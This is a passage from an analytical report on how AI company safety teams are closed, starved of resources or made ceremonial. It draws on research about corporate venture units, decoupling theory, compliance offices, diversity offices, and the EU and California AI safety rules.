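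The leading AI companies sit mostly in the bottom left corner. They expect very fast growth and already have uses for nearly all of their computing power. Unlike a venture unit, a safety team does not exist to replace a weak main business, so growth does not remove the reason for having it. But it competes with the main business for chips, and that competition is most intense when the company is growing fastest. This may help explain why safety teams lost staff and compute in years when their companies were raising or earning record sums.

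Companies sometimes revive work they have cut back or closed. Baxter International, a medical products company, narrowed its programme for unusual innovations to ideas close to its core business within three years, but a new chief executive later widened the search again. OpenAI announced a new team, Mission Alignment, four months after it dissolved Superalignment. A new team still has to recruit staff and win trust from scratch.

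### Contact with executives and other units

Waves like these affect many units at once, but some units survive a downturn that closes others. In late 2001, as the dotcom boom was ending, Hill and Birkinshaw sent questionnaires to the heads of 447 venture units, mostly from an industry directory. Of these units, 120 were already inactive, and the heads of 95 of the remaining 327 replied (29 per cent). In December 2003, Hill and Birkinshaw telephoned the 95 units, reached 81 and searched public records for the rest. They counted a unit as a survivor if it was still investing within its original parent. By this test, 73 had survived and 22 had closed.

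In the questionnaire, Hill and Birkinshaw asked each head how much the unit aimed to build new capabilities for its parent, for example by creating breakthrough technologies or watching emerging ones. They also asked how much the unit aimed to use what the parent already had, such as its assets and talented staff. They call a unit that does both "ambidextrous", and measured this by multiplying the two scores.

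They also asked how often the unit's members talked to the parent's senior executives, people in its other business units and outside venture capital investors, and used the frequency of contact as a measure of how strong each relationship was.

Units that scored high on both aims were more likely to survive, and units in frequent contact with all three groups were more likely to do so. Hill and Birkinshaw explain this as a form of brokerage. In one case a unit's manager heard about a start-up from outside investors, arranged a deal between it and one of the parent's business units, and persuaded the parent to invest. The start-up did well, and the manager could not have put the deal together without all three relationships.

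This mechanism could work for a safety team. A team that improves the safety of current products while developing methods for future systems gives executives a reason to keep it until its long-term research matures. Google DeepMind's main safety group has moved in this direction with its work on Gemini. Outside testers and academic researchers would be the nearest equivalent to the outside investors.

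The statistical support for the theory is limited. The full path from relationships through the two aims to survival has a P-value of 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. The model appears to have about 15 predictors, including controls, but 22 closures would support only about two. The units' heads supplied almost all the data apart from survival, and they rated how important each aim was, which may differ from what the unit did. Hill and Birkinshaw collected the answers on contact and aims at the same time, and they accept that each may cause the other.

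In the same data, survival correlated with contact with senior executives (0.21) and with outside investors (0.26), but not significantly with contact with other business units. A correlation of 0.21 is about what we would see if 32 per cent of the units with little executive contact had closed, against 14 per cent of those with a lot. With 95 units, the true correlation could be anywhere from almost zero to about 0.4. This is the most direct evidence available that units with more access to senior executives are more likely to survive, although executives might also talk more to units they already intend to keep.

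The sample also includes only units that were still operating in late 2001 and whose heads replied. More than a quarter of the listed units had closed before they could reply, so the conditions that help a unit survive its first year may differ from those that helped the units in the sample. The next two years were a severe downturn, when many parent companies reviewed their venture units and asked the managers to justify them. Contact with executives may matter more during such a review than in a calm period.

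Hill and Birkinshaw (2007), in *Strategy-Organization Configurations in Corporate Venture Units*, had already sorted the same units by whether their organisation suited exploring new possibilities or making money from existing assets. Sixteen of the 52 exploring units closed (31 per cent), compared with 3 of the 33 others (9 per cent), although the exploring units had performed no worse against their parents' expectations. When the units were sorted by their stated aims instead, the gap narrowed to 30 per cent against 14 per cent.

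The two papers are hard to reconcile. In the later one, aiming to build new capabilities was associated with slightly better odds of survival, and using existing ones had no clear effect alone. The difference probably comes from how Hill and Birkinshaw measured exploration, and with about 20 closures, a few units could change either result. The papers do agree that a unit that only explores is in a weak position, because its results are distant and uncertain and executives find them hard to judge.

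This fits the contrast at OpenAI between Superalignment and Safety Systems. It also suggests that a long-term alignment group could close even if its research were excellent.

### New chief executives and lost sponsors

Ma found that units were no more likely to close in a year when the parent changed its chief executive. This is a partial test of whether losing a supportive executive makes closure more likely, which should be the case if access to executives helps units survive. Shareholder influence, measured by the stakes of large institutional investors and the number of company rules restricting shareholders' rights, did not predict closure either.

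Ma's null result on changes of chief executive is less precise than it looks. The coefficient is 0.022, and the figure beside it, apparently a t-statistic, implies a standard error of about 0.04. But with 329 closures, the standard error for a yes-or-no predictor in this kind of model cannot be smaller than about 0.11, so something is wrong with the reported figures or with how the model scales them. If companies change chief executives about every six years, a more realistic standard error is at least 0.15, which means a new chief executive could lower the closure rate by a quarter or raise it by more than a third. Ma also looked only at the year of the change, but a new chief executive may take a year or two to review a small unit.

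For *Rise & Fall of Corporate Entrepreneurship*, Lang, Ortt and colleagues (2025) interviewed the heads and staff of three closed German innovation units. Such units develop new businesses and often try to make the parent company work more like a start-up. None of the three lasted more than about four years.

The first belonged to a family-owned adhesives company with about 1,000 employees. Its five staff had a budget and a credit card but no agreed targets, and they kept their own goals "under the radar" to work freely. They thought they were building businesses for the long term, while management thought it had hired a think tank and expected new prototypes every two weeks. The company closed the unit after two years.

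The second unit belonged to an automotive company with about 100,000 employees. The previous board had wanted new business models, and several departments had opened similar units of their own. A new chief executive then refocused the company on its core business and cost cutting. The new management judged the unit by its immediate financial return, which was low because its projects needed years to mature. Adapting the unit would have required a third redesign and different staff. The company sold it in 2020.

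The third was a start-up investment unit at an even larger car-industry company. The chief executive and the finance chief backed it directly, and it met its targets. The company closed it in 2024, after two years, to cut costs when its main market weakened.

Lang and colleagues list the loss of a sponsor among the possible reasons for closure, reasoning that a new executive may care less about a predecessor's prestige project. Their cases only partly support this idea. The second unit closed after a new chief executive arrived, but interviewees described a change of strategy, and none identified a particular sponsor's departure as the cause. The third closed when money ran short, despite support from the top.

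Lang and colleagues studied only units that had closed, so they cannot show how many similar units survive a change of chief executive. Ma can show this because the sample includes units that carried on. But Ma could not observe who protected each unit. If the sponsor was a research director or a finance chief, their departure would not appear in the data. Lang and colleagues interviewed people from inside the units but none of the executives who closed them, and staff may prefer to blame a new boss rather than their own results.

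Both could be right if new chief executives close some units and revive others, as happened at Baxter. The average effect would be near zero, even though a change of chief executive decides what happens to particular units. A unit's survival would depend on the new chief executive's strategy. At Google DeepMind, the orders to Koray Kavukcuoglu to deliver results quickly would then be a worse sign for the safety team than Demis Hassabis stepping down.

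## How does a surviving team lose its resources or become ceremonial?

A safety team that escapes closure can still lose its resources or become ceremonial, and the two are easy to confuse. A team is ceremonial if nobody acts on its reports, even if it has fifty people and a large budget, whereas a team of five that gets a launch postponed is still effective despite its size. The histories of AI teams contain little evidence about either condition. However, organisation scholars have studied the gap between formal structure and practice in schools, government agencies and multinational companies since the 1970s, and researchers have interviewed many people who do responsible AI work.

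### Structures that outsiders expect

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argue that organisations have many departments and procedures that seem to do little for their work because society believes any proper organisation should have them. A personnel department and a safety programme are examples. Meyer and Rowan call these shared beliefs myths because people take them for granted, whether or not anyone has shown that the structures work. An organisation that adopts the expected structures looks responsible to regulators, customers and funders, so it gains legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, even if the structures do nothing for its work.

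The structures that outsiders expect cost money and may fit the daily work badly, and different outsiders may expect incompatible things. An organisation could refuse the structures and lose support, or follow them to the letter and do its work worse. Meyer and Rowan argue that organisations usually avoid this choice by decoupling, which means keeping the structure but loosening its connection to the work. Managers leave goals vague, hand the work to professionals and avoid inspecting it closely. Hospitals, for example, count the patients they treat rather than the patients they cure. Everyone assumes in good faith that the others are doing their jobs, because a close check might expose the gap between the structure and the work.

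If this is right, a ceremonial safety team might outlast an effective one, because it costs little, never delays a launch, and gives the company something to point to when a minister or journalist asks about safety. Nobody has tested this at AI companies. OpenAI closed its Superalignment team despite weeks of bad publicity, when a few researchers with a web page and no claim on its chips would have been cheap to keep. This is some evidence that the team had not become ceremonial, since it was still asking for something expensive.

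### When a company does what it promised and it does not help

Meyer and Rowan described a gap between policy and practice, in which an organisation has a rule but does not follow it. Bromley and Powell (2012) argue in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that another gap, means–ends decoupling, has become more common and matters more. In this case the organisation follows its rule, but the rule does little for the goal it was meant to serve.

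They attribute the change to growing demands for accountability and transparency. When auditors and journalists look inside an organisation, an ignored policy looks dishonest, so the organisation starts to carry it out. *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) reviews the research on both gaps and describes the same sequence: an organisation adopts a policy for show, comes under closer outside monitoring, puts real effort into the policy, and still doesn't achieve the goal. One of its examples is the British police, who adopted part-time working and saw only a marginal rise in part-time posts.

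According to Bromley and Powell, organisations that try to monitor work whose results they cannot see develop more complex internal structures, keep reforming themselves, and divert resources from their main goals. OpenAI's repeated reorganisations of its safety work look like this kind of constant reform, but the company was also reorganising nearly everything else.

*Means versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields* (Wijen, 2014) explains why means–ends decoupling is most likely where results are hard to measure. Wijen's examples are voluntary sustainability standards, such as the labels on timber and fish. He calls a field opaque when observers struggle to see what its members do, connect policies with outcomes, and measure results. Opacity arises because many causes interact, members of the field work in different ways, and outsiders cannot watch them.

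AI safety has all of these features. If nobody uses a company's model to make a weapon for a year, the safety team may have prevented an attack, the model may have been too weak to help, or nobody may have tried. Companies also test their models in different ways, and outsiders usually see only the report.

Suppose a company's policy requires a test for biological misuse before every release. Staff run the test on time for 20 releases, publish the scores, and never change a release because of them. An auditor checking compliance with the policy would find nothing wrong. All 20 models may have been safe. But the company may have set the danger threshold too high for any current model to reach, or the questions may test textbook knowledge when the real danger is help with laboratory work. Or the scores may reach executives two days before a launch they have already announced, and a high score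 may require only a meeting. In any of these cases, the company has followed its policy and gained little protection. If the policy required a delay after a high score and executives released the model anyway, that would be the older gap between policy and practice.

A long run of releases with none held back is evidence that a safety test has become ceremonial, but a short run is almost no evidence. A working test that would hold back one release in ten would still let 20 in a row through about 12 per cent of the time (0.9²⁰), and five in a row 59 per cent of the time. A good test may also never stop a release because developers know it is coming and fix problems earlier. An observer should therefore count the changes that the team's work caused at any stage of development.

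Real tests can become ceremonial without any bad faith. Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers score their models, are bounded and use simplified settings. According to *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), their scores can become the justification for a release while missing the failures that matter most. For example, a safety score from single questions may be a poor guide to long conversations or to a model that uses other software. The paper recommends a structured argument that the particular system is safe in its actual use.

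Wijen also argues that closing one gap can widen the other. People who write a standard worry that companies will adopt it only for show, so they make the rules concrete and uniform and attach strong incentives. But complex problems call for case-by-case judgement, and rigid rules leave little room for it. At an AI company, a fixed set of 400 test questions is easy to audit, but developers can learn to pass it. Letting the safety team choose its own tests gives it a better chance of finding a new danger, but also lets a manager cut the testing short when a deadline approaches, without any outsider noticing.

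Wijen thinks that organisations can reduce this trade-off if they adopt the goal as their own and if rules vary by niche. The argument is theoretical. Studies of sustainability standards disagree about whether the standards improve results, make little difference or are associated with worse ones. We would expect such disagreement in an opaque field, but it does not show that rigid rules are to blame.

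### Pretence and drift

A ceremonial team doesn't prove that the company wanted only the reputation and never meant to do the work. In *Faking it or muddling through?*, Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012) used 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations to study how the firms responded to demands for corporate responsibility. They found that companies under identical pressure separated policy from practice in different ways and for different reasons.

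Some managers faked adherence to policy. This happened where outsiders knew much less than the firm about what it was doing, and it depended on what managers thought was in their interest. In other firms, stakeholders wanted conflicting things, managers in different parts of the firm read the situation differently, and a gap between policy and practice emerged without anyone choosing it.

AI companies meet both conditions. Outsiders know little about their internal testing, and governments, customers, investors and employees want different things from them. These conditions alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a particular ceremonial team is a pretence or the result of drift.

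Variation between groups is one clue that a safety team has become ceremonial through drift rather than deliberate pretence. With drift, one product group may consult the team early while another has never heard of it, depending on who runs each group. Pretence should look more uniform, because somebody senior has decided what the team may affect. Executives who want a working team but have let it drift can fix the problem by giving it a clear place in the launch process, but those who are pretending will do that only if someone outside forces them.

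A weakness in Crilly and colleagues' evidence is that a manager who was faking has good reason to describe the faking as a muddle, although the interviews with outsiders offer some check. Seventeen companies are also too few to estimate how common either pattern is.

### What responsible AI staff described before 2023

Most of the evidence from inside AI companies comes from interviews with responsible AI staff. In interviews that Rakova and colleagues held in late 2019, staff said that companies usually acted because of catastrophic press coverage, or the fear of it. One way to get executives' attention was to ask in a meeting what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. Several interviewees said that colleagues listened to their concerns because they were senior, so a junior person with the same concern might have been ignored.

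*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) uses decoupling theory to interpret 25 interviews, 21 of them with people who had worked on ethics or responsible AI. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at industry talks and workshops in 2022. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to several hundred thousand. Product teams were mostly friendly to ethics staff, but leaders had given the ethics staff little authority and few resources, so the staff had to persuade each team to work with them. Ali and colleagues call these staff "ethics entrepreneurs" and describe three obstacles they faced.

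Product managers controlled time and money, and ethics staff met resistance when their advice threatened a launch date. Product teams often asked for a review only after they had trained the model, when a serious objection was hardest to act on. A former engineer at a large company said that no vice-president would stand up for her team if it got in the way of somebody's launch. A director at a company that academics had criticised several times for racial bias in its algorithms said he had never needed to consult the fairness team.

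Companies also rewarded what they could measure. Managers judged product teams on revenue or monthly users, and neither reflected the harm that ethics staff had prevented. An intern at a company that made its money from user engagement had to find evidence that a harmful feature would cost more than slowing it down would, and he saw no evidence that strong while he was there. Engineers who received a fairness toolkit asked whether they needed to score 80 or 85 per cent, and often there was no good answer. Ali and colleagues note that ethics staff then spent time trying to measure a goal that might not be measurable instead of putting safeguards in place. Bromley and Powell describe this diversion of resources.

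The other obstacle was reorganisation, which technology companies do often in the hope of working faster. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects colleagues had already tried. Reorganisation especially harms teams without formal authority. If ethics staff get a model changed because they know the engineer who can change it, moving that engineer removes their influence, even though their headcount, budget and job titles stay the same.

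A founding leader's exit can probably do the same damage even when the company intends to keep the team. A successor with the same title often doesn't know, as the founder did, which executive will take a call the evening before a launch.

Both groups of interviewees may be unrepresentative. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from their company's lawyers. People with the worst stories may have been the least free to talk, or contented people may have seen no reason to talk. Almost everyone in the two studies worked on responsible AI, and most departments in most companies would say they need more staff and authority. Neither study compares responsible AI with other work in the same company, such as security or privacy.

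### What has changed since

Deng and colleagues reviewed 161 studies published from 2019 to August 2025. Those published before about 2023 mostly describe improvised work, in which developers found bias by chance and few documented what they had done. Later studies describe regular fairness tests, staff whose performance targets include documentation, and oversight committees that check products against risk thresholds before release. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they thought their field was taking AI ethics more seriously.

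Responsible AI teams are still understaffed in recent studies. Start-ups offer even less support than large companies because they are struggling to stay in business and seldom have a dedicated team. In two studies, from 2024 and 2025, practitioners had so little time that they could check for bias only superficially.

Such shortages can make a weakened team ceremonial. A team with too little time runs only the quickest tests, which find less. Its reports give executives fewer reasons to act, so executives stop waiting for them, and the team finds it harder to justify its next request for staff. Some of the people who could do better work then leave. Deng and colleagues document most of these steps, though not the whole sequence in any one company. Practitioners in several studies feared that their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise, and some said that colleagues avoided responsible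 AI because other work came with more resources.

Companies have therefore partly closed the gap between policy and practice, as Bromley and Powell would predict, but they now run a greater risk that their practices won't achieve the goals behind them. Deng and colleagues warn of symbolic compliance, in which a company sets up committees and paperwork that change none of its decisions. Review boards with outside members are still rare, and those that exist often lack clear authority.

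It is uncertain how far these findings apply to the leading AI developers in 2026, because most of the 161 studies concern older kinds of AI, such as systems that score loan applications. Deng and colleagues say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The literature also mostly records what staff think happens, since 106 of the studies rely mainly on interviews and only two ran controlled experiments.

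The leading developers publish more about their tests than most of the companies in these studies, but little about what follows from the results. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) found that outside checks on these developers mostly cover narrow technical claims, with little evidence of checks on company-wide governance or on whether developers follow their own safety frameworks.

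### Telling a weakened team from a ceremonial one

The most useful question to ask a company is who can stop a release. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes that every developer publicly name who can, not counting people who can only recommend stopping or request a delay. Its model is a rocket launch, where the launch director asks each station and a single "no-go" holds the rocket. In Rakova and colleagues' workshop, several groups likewise thought a veto was worth having only if nobody could overrule it.

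Many useful teams have no veto, though, and a team may have one on paper that it would never dare use. Other signs help show whether a team has become ceremonial.

| Sign | Weakened team | Ceremonial team |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on models and releases | fewer changes than before, but some | no changes over many releases |
| Timing of its findings | often late | usually after executives have fixed the launch date |
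| Objections | executives answer them, and sometimes refuse | executives leave them unanswered |
| Public output | shrinks, or admits to gaps | stays complete, whatever happens to the staff |
| Complaints of people who leave | too few people, too few chips, too little time | nobody acted on their work |

The signs in the table are inferences from the research above, and nobody has tested them on a set of teams. The row on public output is the most likely to mislead outsiders. A weakened team misses deadlines and leaves out tests, so it can look worse than a ceremonial team that publishes a full report for every model.

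By these signs, Superalignment was weakened in its last months, since Leike complained of a shortage of compute. OpenAI's pre-release testing kept GPT-6.1 Astra from launching in autumn 2026, so it was not ceremonial then. Microsoft's Ethics and Society team is harder to classify, because employees and the company disagree about whether Microsoft acted on the team's memo about living artists. If the employees were right, the team had lost both its resources and its influence before it closed.

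A single refusal is weak evidence in any of these cases, because executives can read a warning carefully and reasonably decide to accept the risk. Stronger evidence is whether executives ever side with the team, and whether they give reasons when they don't.

### How a paper procedure becomes real

Decoupling can also reverse. In *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), the sociologist András Tilcsik followed a government agency in a post-communist country that had officially adopted a formula for dividing up its budget. Its officials disliked the formula, which outsiders had pressed on them, and went on allocating money by their own judgement. To keep up appearances, the agency hired new people to run the calculations and write the documents, and their training had taught them to believe in the method. As these people grew in number and rose to more powerful posts, the agency began to use the formula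 in practice.

The agency had brought in the policy's supporters so that it could pretend to follow the policy. A ceremonial safety team might bring in supporters of safety work in the same way, because it needs people who can run credible tests, and most people with that skill care about the results. Some will later become managers, or move to product groups and take their standards with them.

But this seems less likely at an AI company. Tilcsik's new staff gained power over years, while two of OpenAI's safety teams lasted 10 and 16 months. Safety researchers whom executives ignore can also find jobs at rivals within weeks, so the most committed may leave first. And promotion probably depends more on building successful models than on testing them.

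A new leader can close the gap between policy and practice much faster, but this can do harm. Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) reports two years of observation at an American elementary school. The school had long accepted the idea of holding teachers accountable, but teachers ran their classrooms much as they liked. Then a new principal began to enforce the policy, partly by monitoring what teachers did in class. The teachers lost their sense of what good work was, the school fell into turmoil, and many teachers turned against the principal.

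If a new head of safety insisted on a sign-off that had been a formality for years, product groups would probably react the same way, because they would have planned their launches assuming they would get it. The principal had formal authority over the teachers, but a head of safety rarely has any over product groups. A newcomer would therefore need the chief executive's open support from the start, and might do better to announce that the sign-off will become binding from the next model onwards.

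Staff can also try to put the policy into practice themselves, without relying on management. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them build a better product. This works well when the harm is also a quality problem, as when a speech recogniser fails on some accents. It works badly for catastrophic misuse, because a model that gives excellent advice on growing a pathogen is a better product by the usual measures.

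### Whether to keep a ceremonial team

A team that can recover may be worth keeping even while nobody listens to it. It has trained people, working tests and an established right to see new models, all of which take a long time to rebuild. Employees and outsiders can also hold the company to the team's published promises.

A ceremonial team does harm beyond the cost of its salaries. Governments and customers may rely on a safeguard that does not exist. Executives can reject a proposal for a stronger team by saying the company already has a safety team. Good researchers spend years on work that changes nothing when they could be useful elsewhere.

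Whether to keep a ceremonial team depends partly on how fast it is losing skilled people. For example, if the team has a 10 per cent chance each year of regaining its influence and a 30 per cent chance of losing too many skilled people to be revived, its chance of recovering in time is 10 / (10 + 30), or one in four. If the company could cut the yearly chance of losing those people to 10 per cent, the chance of recovery would rise to one in two. Nobody knows the real rates at AI companies, but the example shows why even a small yearly chance of recovery can justify keeping a team whose members stay, while a fairly high one may not be enough if they are leaving.

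The work the team still does matters as much. If its members test every new model properly and write candid reports that executives ignore, a new chief executive, or the same one after a frightening accident, could start acting on those reports the next day. If they have drifted into writing reassuring summaries of other groups' tests, executives would have nothing to act on, and the company would have to build a new team. Closing such a team would at least stop outsiders from relying on it.

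## Do laws and public commitments keep a team alive?

Companies often keep a ceremonial team because outsiders expect one. Outsiders can also pass laws, attach conditions to corporate deals and ask for public promises. Most such rules for AI companies date from 2025 or later, too recent to show whether they keep safety teams alive. Corporate ethics and compliance offices have a longer record. Like safety teams, they bring in no revenue, sometimes stand in the way of profitable plans and succeed when nothing goes wrong. American law has given companies a reason to have them since 1991.

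### Why companies employ compliance officers

In November 1991 the US Sentencing Commission, which writes sentencing rules for federal courts, introduced guidelines for punishing companies. A judge starts from a base fine, usually tied to what the crime gained or cost, and multiplies it by a range that depends on the company's culpability score, which starts at five points. The judge adds points if, for example, senior managers took part in the crime, and subtracts three if the company already had an effective programme for preventing and detecting violations.

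With a base fine of $10 million and a score of five, the range is $10 million to $20 million. An effective programme cuts the score to two and the range to $4 million to $8 million. If the company also reports the crime promptly, cooperates and accepts responsibility, the score falls to zero and the range to $500,000 to $2 million. To qualify for the programme discount, a company had to put specific senior people in charge, which gave it a direct reason to appoint a compliance officer. About 450 officials, executives, lawyers and academics attended a 1995 symposium on these "carrot and stick" incentives, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Corporate Crime in America*.

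Judges gave the sentencing discount for compliance programmes to only about a dozen of the nearly 5,000 organisations they sentenced in the guidelines' first thirty years. One reason may be that companies with good programmes seldom reach sentencing. In 1999 the Justice Department told its prosecutors to consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge it. Later guidance has them ask whether the compliance staff have enough seniority, money and independence.

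Prosecutors can also settle through a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge and suspend it, often for about three years, while the company pays a penalty and improves its compliance. If the company breaks the agreement, they can take the original charge to court. Until the agreement ends, closing the compliance office could therefore revive the criminal case, a protection that few other corporate departments have.

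Company law and stock exchange rules add to the pressure. According to *In Search of Effective Ethics and Compliance Programs* (2014), directors of Delaware companies must try in good faith to ensure their company has an adequate internal reporting system, and companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange or NASDAQ must have an ethics code.

### What the first years produced

In *Corporate Ethics Practices in the Mid-1990s* (2013, a reprint of their 1999 article), Weaver, Treviño and Cochran surveyed the ethics practices companies had adopted a few years after the guidelines took effect. They telephoned the 1,000 largest American industrial and service companies to learn who was most responsible for ethics, and in late 1994 sent questionnaires to the 990 people they identified. Of these, 254 (26 per cent) replied.

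| Feature | Share of the 254 companies |
|---|---|
| Some formal document on ethics or conduct | 98% |
| A separate code of ethics | about 76% |
| One officer responsible for ethics | 54% |
| An ethics or compliance office | 30% |
| An office with at least two full-time professional staff | about 14% |
| An officer who spent more than 90% of working time on ethics | about 7% |

Almost every company had a document on ethics, but very few had people whose main job was to make it work. More than half of the officers responsible for ethics spent a tenth of their time on it or less. Although 72 per cent of the heads of ethics offices reported to an executive vice-president or someone more senior, about a third of chief executives attended no meeting that year that was mainly about ethics. Half of the companies never asked outsiders to help evaluate their programme.

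The timing suggests that the law mattered. Companies adopted unusually many ethics codes in 1993 and 1994, and 63 per cent of the ethics offices dated from the 1990s. The survey can't show that the guidelines caused this, because defence and financial scandals of the late 1980s may also have led companies to take these steps. Companies that replied averaged about 25,900 employees, against 17,600 for those that did not, so ethics offices were probably rarer among all large companies than the table suggests.

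The same three researchers used survey answers and public records in two further studies of what shaped different parts of ethics programmes. *Corporate ethics programs as control systems* (1999) distinguishes a programme's scope (how much it includes) from its orientation (whether it mainly polices rules or mainly encourages employees to act on shared values). Outside conditions had more influence on scope, while executives' commitment to ethics had more influence on orientation.

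*Integrated and decoupled corporate social performance* (1999) examines how closely ethics programmes connect to daily work. A code of conduct is easy to separate from that work, whereas ethics criteria in each manager's performance review are much harder to ignore. Outside pressure encouraged the elements that are easy to separate, while executives' commitment encouraged both kinds. However, the survey answers come from a single period, so having an active programme may have made executives more committed.

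If AI companies respond in the same way, a law would produce more safety teams, job titles and published frameworks, while each team's influence would still depend on the executives above it. When a founding leader or sponsor left, the law could stop the company from closing the team, but without a committed executive the team could become ceremonial. A researcher who counted only closures would then overestimate how much the law had helped.

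### Did the offices last?

Fifteen years later, the elements that had been rare were common. *Highlights of ethics research* (Journal of Accountancy, 2014) describes a 2010 survey by James Weber and David Wasieleski of members of a professional association for ethics and compliance officers. The share of companies with an anonymous phone line for ethical concerns had risen from about half in the earlier survey to 95 per cent. Nearly three quarters used ethical criteria in performance reviews, promotions or pay, a practice that is hard to keep separate from how a company is run. The officers named laws as the strongest incentive for having a programme, ahead of their leaders' values and pressure from competitors or the community.

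The comparison exaggerates the growth. Weaver and colleagues wrote to nearly all of the 1,000 largest companies, while Weber and Wasieleski asked only people who already worked in ethics and compliance. A company that had closed its ethics office would probably have had nobody in the association to answer. Neither survey followed the same offices from year to year, so we can't calculate a closure rate like the one for venture units.

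Still, compliance programmes were widespread in 2010, soon after the worst recession in decades, whereas most of the venture programmes that large companies started around 1970 had gone by the end of that decade. The legal reasons for having a compliance office grew stronger in the decade before 2010. After a series of accounting scandals, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which directed the U.S. Sentencing Commission to review its guidelines. The following year, according to the Commission, an advisory group recommended a separate guideline defining an effective compliance programme. Demand for compliance work therefore did not depend on how much spare money a company had.

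Compliance offices lasted, but they did not end corporate crime. *In Search of Effective Ethics and Compliance Programs* describes misconduct as still pervasive in 2014, more than two decades after the guidelines. There might have been more misconduct without the offices, so their effect is hard to judge. It would be just as hard to judge a law on AI safety teams by counting accidents.

### Following through on a promise

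Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, asked when companies that promise to police themselves do so. They studied American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to check their own compliance and report violations. Sites were more likely to follow through if regulators closely monitored them and their competitors, and if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of punishment.

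Inspections help companies keep voluntary promises, but threats do not. One explanation is that a company that volunteers under threat wants the threat to go away, and making the promise achieves that. A company that volunteers without a threat is more likely to have its own reasons, and regular inspections stop it from neglecting the promise when managers get busy.

Sites with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to do what they had promised. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but cannot replace enforcement.

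Conditions at AI companies are less favourable because no inspector routinely checks how many chips a safety team received, whereas environmental inspectors can measure what comes out of a factory's chimney. The finding about poor records is easier to apply. When a company makes a new promise about a safety team, outsiders should give more weight to whether it kept earlier promises than to the wording of the new one.

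### When the pressure reverses

Corporate diversity offices show what can happen to a unit when outsiders stop wanting it. Many American companies appointed chief diversity officers after the police killing of George Floyd in 2020 set off nationwide protests. By 2023, 59 per cent of the 500 largest had one, according to Fortune (2024). Their average tenure was 2.9 years, the shortest of any senior executive post, compared with seven years for chief executives.

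But the share of companies with a diversity officer rose slightly between 2022 and 2023. While outsiders wanted companies to have diversity officers, companies hired enough of them to make up for the departures. A field can therefore grow despite high turnover among its leaders, which is another reason not to read too much into the resignation of a safety team's head.

Corporate diversity jobs of all kinds rose from about 7,000 in 2016 to 20,000 in 2023, then fell to about 17,000 in 2025, according to the American Planning Association's *Corporations Drop DEI*. The slowdown had begun by March 2023, when SHRM's *Why Are DEI Roles Disappearing?* reported that openings were becoming scarce after record gains, citing LinkedIn data on more than 500,000 senior executive hires. Public attention and hiring budgets were already falling three months before the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious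 university admissions and almost two years before President Trump issued orders against diversity programmes.

Companies then dropped their public commitments much faster than they cut staff. Morrison (2026), in *Board & Workplace Diversity*, relays figures on companies with a formal policy of including women and people of colour in searches for new directors. Fox Business' *DEI disclosure participation plummets among major companies as corporate pullback continues* (2026) gives the number of companies that submitted their policies to an index run by the Human Rights Campaign Foundation, an LGBTQ rights group.

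| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate diversity jobs | 20,000 (2023) | 17,000 (2025) | −15% |
| S&P 500 companies with a policy on diverse candidates | 40.6% (2024) | 21.7% (2025) | −47% |
| Fortune 500 companies in the equality index | 377 (2025) | 131 (2026) | −65% |

The share of S&P 500 companies with a candidate policy fell again in 2026, to 12.1 per cent, counting only companies that had filed their annual shareholder documents by early March.

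The measures cover different companies and years, and some employers may have kept the staff under new titles. Even so, the pattern is the opposite of what we would expect if diversity offices had been purely ceremonial. A company that cared only about appearances would have cut both the words and the jobs once appearing to support diversity became harmful. Published policies could attract lawsuits or hostile politicians, but employees without public roles did not.

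A safety team could face a similar reversal if a government came to see safety testing as an obstacle to competing with other countries. Companies would probably delete their published commitments first. The team might continue for a while, but its head could no longer quote the company's promises in a dispute over a launch.

### What the new AI rules require

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties came into force on 2 August 2025. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out how to meet them. Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote its chapter on safety and security (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The code is voluntary, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*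 (2025) describes it as the default way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Most leading American developers signed the chapter, but Meta declined.

One commitment in the chapter concerns the people who do the work. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy by an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists the commitment's three parts as "Defining responsibilities", "Allocation of appropriate resources" and "Promotion of a healthy risk culture". The code counts staff, money, information and computing power as resources. The allocation requirement is the closest these rules come to protecting a share of compute for safety, but the company initially decides what amount is "appropriate".

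The rest of the chapter mostly lists tasks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must complete a full risk-management process whenever they make a major deployment decision, such as releasing a new model in the EU. CSET judged the requirements far stricter than industry practice at the time. These requirements could protect safety staff the way launch reports seem to have protected OpenAI's Safety Systems team.

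The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models only since August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

#### California

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they follow the framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

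The law makes a voluntary framework enforceable, but the developer writes the framework and can change it. After a material change, the developer must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a framework says that a particular team will test every model, the developer could close that team, name another group in the revised text and still comply with the law.

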